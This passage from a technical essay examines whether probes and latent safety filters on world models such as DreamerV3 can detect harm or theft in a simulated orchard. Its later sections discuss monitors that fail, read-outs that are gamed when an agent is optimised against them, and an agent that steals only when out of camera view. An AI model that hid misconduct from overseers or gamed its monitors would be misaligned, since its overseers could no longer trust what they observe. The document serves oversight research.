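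Depletion is also hard to test, because DreamerV3's usual rollout is too short. The table shows how likely a picked apple is to grow back under the Commons Harvest regrowth rule, assuming the number of apples nearby stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Within 16 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 99% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A model that confuses a dead patch with one that has a single apple left is wrong about the chance of regrowth by only 1.6 percentage points over 16 steps, but by 63 over 1,000. Training on short rollouts therefore does little to correct this error, except through the critic's estimate of later rewards. We could run the model for more steps than it was trained on, but its errors would have more time to accumulate. It may work better to probe the last state of a short rollout for how many apples each patch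 has left, and calculate the regrowth ourselves.

### Testing a harm probe on imagined states

To audit a harm probe in the orchard, we could save the simulator's state just before many possible collisions and try several actions from each saved state, such as ramming, standing still and stepping aside. All branches from the same saved state would have to go in the same data split, and the test set would need many cases where the choice of action changes the outcome.

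Suppose the probe decodes health well from real frames and detects the real effect of ramming, but detects no injury in the imagined states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn that imagined latent states can drift outside the range of states on which a probe was fitted. We can check for such drift by fitting a new probe directly on imagined states, using the neighbour's real health at that moment as the label. If the new probe succeeds, the imagined states contained information about the injury in a form that the old probe couldn't decode.

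However, the new probe might be computing the consequence itself instead of reading it from the imagined state. That state can encode where everyone stood at the start and which way our agent moved, and the probe could learn from these that walking into someone hurts them. As a control, we should fit the same kind of probe to the starting latent state and the list of actions, without any rollout. Apart from random draws, the imagined state contains no information beyond those inputs. If the probe still does clearly better on the imagined state, the rollout has made the consequence easier to decode, which is good evidence that the model's dynamics represent it.

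If the model fails this test, better training data might help. Liu and Chen's recurrent model correctly continued the motion of two discs after an edit to its latent state. They compared versions trained on different ranges of altered trajectories, and found that including trajectories where both components of a disc's velocity had changed mainly improved the rollouts for that kind of change. For the orchard, we could add the simulator's branches to the world model's training data, so that it trains on what happens both when our agent rams a neighbour and when it doesn't. The branches need no harm labels, so if a harm probe then passed the audit, the model would still have learned about the injuries from ordinary observations and rewards.

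## Can a read-out of harm steer or check an agent?

Researchers in robotics and safe reinforcement learning already train small networks to predict failures from a world model's latent state, and let the predictions overrule the agent. Many of these networks work like probes, though the researchers rarely call them that. The labels are mostly collisions, spills and broken constraints. None of the systems below had a label for harm to another agent, so they show what a harm probe might be useful for in the orchard, but they aren't evidence that anyone has built one.

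### Predicted costs in imagined rollouts

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a head to DreamerV3 that predicts a cost from $(h_t, z_t)$. The target is zero unless the agent breaks a safety rule at that step. Before the agent acts, the system simulates 512 rollouts of 15 steps, each beginning with the proposed action. A critic trained on predicted costs extends the check to 30 steps. The agent takes the action only if at least 99% of the rollouts are predicted to be free of violations. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid costs takes over. The table gives the number of violations over 10 million training steps.

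| Atari game | What counts as a violation | DreamerV3 | With shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Being hit or overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Going out of bounds or shooting too early | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen, or surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 |

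Violations fell by between 21% and 97%, though each result comes from a single training run. A version of DreamerV3 that was only penalised for the same violations did much worse than the shielded one in every game. However, most of these violations hurt the player's own prospects, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the shielded agents scored well because avoiding violations also helped them earn reward. In the orchard, our agent may collect fewer apples if it avoids a neighbour.

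They also prove that the check is reliable if the world model is accurate enough. With their settings, the probability the model gives to every possible event in the next state would have to be within 0.003 of the true one. Nobody has shown that DreamerV3 is close to this accurate, and the errors in imagined rollouts described earlier make it unlikely.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, use a similar cost head for planning. One version imagines many action sequences and keeps those whose predicted cost is under a limit. If enough sequences qualify, it prefers the ones with the highest reward, and if too few do, it prefers the ones with the lowest cost. Other versions turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

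$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

Here $J^R$ is the expected return, $J^C$ the expected total cost and $b$ the limit. Suppose one plan gets 10 apples and injures two neighbours, while another gets 7 apples and injures nobody. With a limit of one injury, the first method rejects the 10-apple plan. With a penalty weight of 1 per injury, that plan still scores higher, by 8 to 7, and only a weight above 1.5 reverses the choice. The weight therefore has to adapt to the costs the agent incurs. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

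### Failures that have become unavoidable

A classifier that detects a failure only once it has happened is too late to prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute a second quantity, the safety value of a latent state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

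The classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative if the state is already a failure, and $z'$ is the next latent state the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is therefore negative if a failure has happened or if no action can prevent it. The latent safety filter lets the agent act freely until $V$ gets close to zero, then switches to the actions that keep $V$ highest.

Depletion has this structure too. In the earlier orchard, eight agents each pick four apples a round, and the stock collapses if it starts below 52. If our agent stops picking, the threshold falls to about 45. With 50 apples and the others picking as before, an ideal filter would let our agent pick this round, because the next round would start with 48 apples and the stock could still recover if our agent stopped then. At 48, the filter would stop our agent from picking, because another full harvest would reduce the next round's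 starting stock to 42, and the orchard would then collapse whatever our agent did. A classifier for "no apples left" would give no warning at either point.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. They used an RSSM and started from a DreamerV3 policy that was already penalized for toppling. The filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% of 50 trials and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one example, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

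Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real robot that lifts an open bag of Skittles, this time with a world model built on a pretrained image encoder. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs, and adding the filter cut this to 26.4%. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. The filter still worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, but the dynamics model couldn't predict how they would move. A harm filter could fail in the same way if a new kind of neighbour looked familiar but was easier to injure.

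The training data for the Skittles filter included 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and a person marked the failures in the images. A filter for injuries would likewise need a world model trained on examples of injuries.

A safety filter can account for a world model's prediction errors by measuring them as the agent acts. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one it infers from the new observation. The method uses the size of recent errors to construct a set of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that set. This makes the filter more cautious when the model has been wrong, but an error that hasn't yet appeared in any observation can't widen the set.

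### Dangers that the latent state leaves out

A filter can't react to a danger that its input doesn't contain. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. They trained Dreamer world models on colour video, with and without infrared. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

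A linear probe detects overheating in advance, and balanced accuracy is the better measure of how well it does so. On the encoded colour images, the probe's accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy was only 62.6%. On the infrared images, its balanced accuracy was 98.3%.

Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but tended to do so too early and at inconsistent temperatures because the colour images contained little information about temperature. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating without being able to estimate the wax's temperature. Similarly, a world model that had to predict neighbours' health during training might learn that stepping aside prevents injuries, even if its inputs didn't show who was already hurt.

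Kim and colleagues' other task is closer to the ownership problem because it depends on a hidden fact. A robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. They set each filter's threshold to allow about 12% of spills, and both filters allowed the pouring motion in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with a touch sensor allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. A theft filter whose latent state didn't distinguish Blue's basket from an abandoned one would likewise either permit thefts or refuse nearly every basket.

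Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, quantify how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to stop the unsafe ones. They sort similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share to stop every unsafe action in the data. For example, if one cell holds nine harmless steps and one collision, the filter must refuse all ten to prevent the collision.

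Their test used a maze in which a ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block appears in the camera image but not in the data on the ball's position and speed. They compared three places to introduce the safety labels, and set every filter to miss about 2% of hazards overall. To test whether each filter responded to the block, they used 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

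| Where the safety labels enter | Scene pairs separated | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model's own training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter met its overall target of 2% but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A harm monitor could likewise meet an average error target by detecting common beam injuries and still miss most injuries of a rarer kind. It therefore makes sense to set and report error rates for each kind of harm.

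The world model in this test learns by predicting latent states rather than reconstructing images, and such training tends to discard features like a random block. A model that reconstructs images, such as Dreamer, might have kept it. The results also come from one maze, with one training run for each of the first two designs.

The separate encoder, which works directly from the camera image and not from the agent's world model, made the best monitor. That may be the better design for preventing injuries, but it can't show whether the agent's world model represents injuries.

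### Constraints that change

What counts as theft depends on a norm, so an ownership filter would need to work under different norms without retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a failure at run time, then avoids latent states that are too similar to that failure. This suits visible failures but wouldn't suit theft, because a stolen apple looks the same as any other apple.

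*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) specifies constraints in words instead, such as "avoid the milk box". Its filter uses features from a model that combines images, instructions and the robot's joint positions, rather than a recurrent world model. The same scene can therefore have different safety values under different instructions. In one test the robot touched the named object in 26% of trials and an unnamed one in 74%, so the filter wasn't keeping it away from everything. An instruction to avoid Blue's basket might work similarly, but the instruction would then supply the owner, which we wanted the latent state to contain.

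The filter did not reliably prevent collisions. With camera input, it reduced them from 76% to 46% of trials in a grasping task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. The robot's success rate in grasping also fell from 100% to 40%, and the share of dirt it wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. Tabbara and colleagues also tested eleven vision-language models as a source of failure labels, and the most accurate detected only 56.4% of failures.

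### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can label situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose a method called ReQueST that generates imagined trajectories, asks a user to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the answers. It chooses each trajectory $\tau$ to maximise

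$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model and keeps it realistic. $J$ is a measure of how useful the answer would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn. They favour trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything the user has labelled so far. The high-reward ones matter because they can reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly approves of.

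This is a promising way to find out which concept of harm a user has in mind. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a trolley that can stay on its track or switch to another. Someone who counts lives and someone who objects to redirecting the trolley disagree only when switching would kill fewer people but still kill someone. They give the same answers when one track is empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. The equivalent in the orchard would be the collision that a third agent was about to cause anyway, where the harm labels differ.

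In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But the users in these experiments were programs that knew the correct labels. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz and colleagues, 2022) tested the same approach with human contractors in a first-person task of collecting objects, and reduced unsafe behaviour to about a tenth of its level under standard reinforcement learning.

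The method depends on the imagined trajectory matching what would really happen. If the world model leaves an injury out of the trajectory, the user will mark the step as safe, and the reward model will learn that ramming is harmless.

### Training a model to be readable

A designer who wants a fact to be decodable can put the probe into the training loss, as in the Memory Maze experiment where this helped the agent find more targets. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tested this more systematically on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The world model, a recurrent network, received only the distances to obstacles. Its loss was

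$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{k,t} \big(w_k^\top r_t - f_{k,t}\big)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the recurrent state and $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of feature $k$, such as the bird's height, speed or angle.

The network's predictions improved as $\lambda$ rose, even at 64, the largest value Zahorodnii tried, although one might expect the probe term to use up capacity needed for prediction. The improvement was about as large as from doubling the network's size. Training was also more stable. With 256 units, 62.5% of networks finished without diverging, compared with 10% without the probe term.

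Features that were not in the loss also became easier to decode. Without the probe term, they were no more decodable than in an untrained network. Supervising positions and health in the orchard might therefore make other base facts easier to decode too. But the features tested all describe the same bird and pipes, and an apple's position is much less closely related to who owns it.

A read-out can also be a sentence. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which trains a transformer to turn a sequence of Dreamer's latent states into a description. A hand-written program with access to the simulator's true state generates the training descriptions. The trained transformer can describe an imagined rollout before the agent acts. One proposed use is to find out which possessions a household robot is about to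 throw away.

In environments without chance events, the descriptions matched what happened when the agent carried out the plan. With chance events, descriptions of several rollouts together approximated the range of outcomes. By default, the translation loss also updates the world model, but blocking those updates made little difference to the translations. This suggests the latent states already contained most of the information the descriptions needed, although a transformer is a powerful decoder and may compute some of that information itself.

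A translator can only describe what its training descriptions cover. If the program that generates them writes "the agent takes an apple from the basket" regardless of who filled the basket, nothing in the training would lead the translator to report a theft. To get reports of harm or theft, the designer would have to write those concepts into the program, which would require the same choices of default and norm as before.

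Barker and Leonetti also use the translations as a reward, training an agent to reach latent states whose descriptions match a requested goal. This worked about as well as training on the goal's true reward. But optimising an agent against a read-out can make the read-out less reliable, because the agent is rewarded for anything that produces the desired reading, even if that reading is false.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, outline a way to put a person in the loop. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned by copying demonstrations and has no separate world model. Molinari and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations how its encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. They predicted the change rather than the next scene because consecutive scenes are so similar that copying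 the current one would score well. Probes of the activations did better than probes of the scene encoding itself, so the network's later layers contain some extra information about what will happen next.

In the proposed pipeline, a sparse autoencoder would break the predicted change into recognisable features, and a person would approve or veto the action. The probing results don't establish that any such feature corresponds to an injury. A person shown "arm moves left" and "object tips over" could veto an obvious accident, but would have to infer anything about harm or ownership.

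### A theft the judge can't see

Some broader proposals for AI design assume that such read-outs will work. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun describes an agent that plans with a world model by minimising costs, some of them built in and unchangeable. Huang and colleagues describe these costs as reflecting the agent's level of discomfort. Designers could add costs for hurting people as guardrails. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes describes the brain as having "thought assessors", learned predictors that use the current thought to forecast bodily and emotional responses, such as fear. More primitive circuits supply the correct answers in hindsight. An AI could have similar assessors for harm. Both designs need a way to connect the word "harm" to a learned latent state, and outside a simulator people would often have to supply the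 labels.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the main objection, which is that a predictor trained on human labels may learn what a human judge would say rather than what happened. In the paper's example, a thief could take a diamond from a guarded vault and tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there.

Suppose our agent takes apples from Blue's basket, and a judge labels clips of play from a camera on a pole. Of 1,000 clips, 100 contain a theft, but a tree blocks the camera's view in 20 of these, so the judge labels only the other 80 as thefts. A probe that detects theft perfectly would fail to match 20 labels. Training therefore favours a probe that detects "theft in view of the camera", which would match them all. Removing the 20 clips doesn't solve the problem, because both probes would match all the remaining labels and the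 data wouldn't favour the right one.

One reply is to use a simple probe, since working out what a judge would conclude from a video seems to take more computation than reading off whether a theft occurred, and a linear probe can only weigh up what the latent state already contains. This might be enough in many cases. But an agent that is punished only when somebody sees it steal benefits from encoding whether it is in view, and "theft in view" could then be easier to read from the latent state than theft itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways of favouring the honest answer, including penalties for complicated or slow predictors, and construct cases in which each could fail. They are looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that simple probes usually fail.

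Another reply is to give the judge better information. Kim and colleagues labelled overheating from infrared images, so the labels were right even when the colour camera showed nothing unusual. In the orchard, we could add cameras or let the judge replay a clip from another angle. Fewer thefts would be hidden, but the judge would still miss any that no sensor recorded.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling the judge's mistakes. They start from an experiment in which people approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If we know that the judge believed the hand was holding the ball, we can credit the approval to grasping instead of to what the hand really did. In their theory, the true value of a trajectory $\xi$ and the judge's feedback on an observation $o$ are

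$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present, $\varepsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much the judge likes the feature.

In a simple example, a judge's feedback depends on two features, apples gained and apples stolen. In one clip, the agent steals an apple out of sight, and the judge believes that it picked one from a tree. The believed features are $(1, 0)$ and the feedback is +1, so gaining an apple is worth 1. In another clip, the judge sees a theft, so the believed features are $(1, 1)$, and the feedback is −4. Stealing an apple therefore carries a penalty of 5. The correct value of the hidden theft is then −4, although the judge rated it +1. If the judge had never seen a theft,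 the penalty would remain unknown. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

However, the calculation requires already knowing that the hidden event was a theft. We can use the belief model to estimate how bad the judge would consider the theft, but we still need another way to detect it, which the probe was supposed to provide. Lang and Forré suggest building the features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, in the hope that these contain everything the judge cares about, but they haven't tested this.

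In a game, we can measure how serious the problem is, because the simulator records every theft. We could fit two probes to the same latent states, one with the judge's labels and one with the simulator's, then compare them on thefts the camera missed. If only the probe fitted to the simulator's labels detects them, the latent state contains the information, and training on the judge's labels made the other probe ignore it. If neither does, the fault may lie in the world model or the class of probe, and a better judge won't help.
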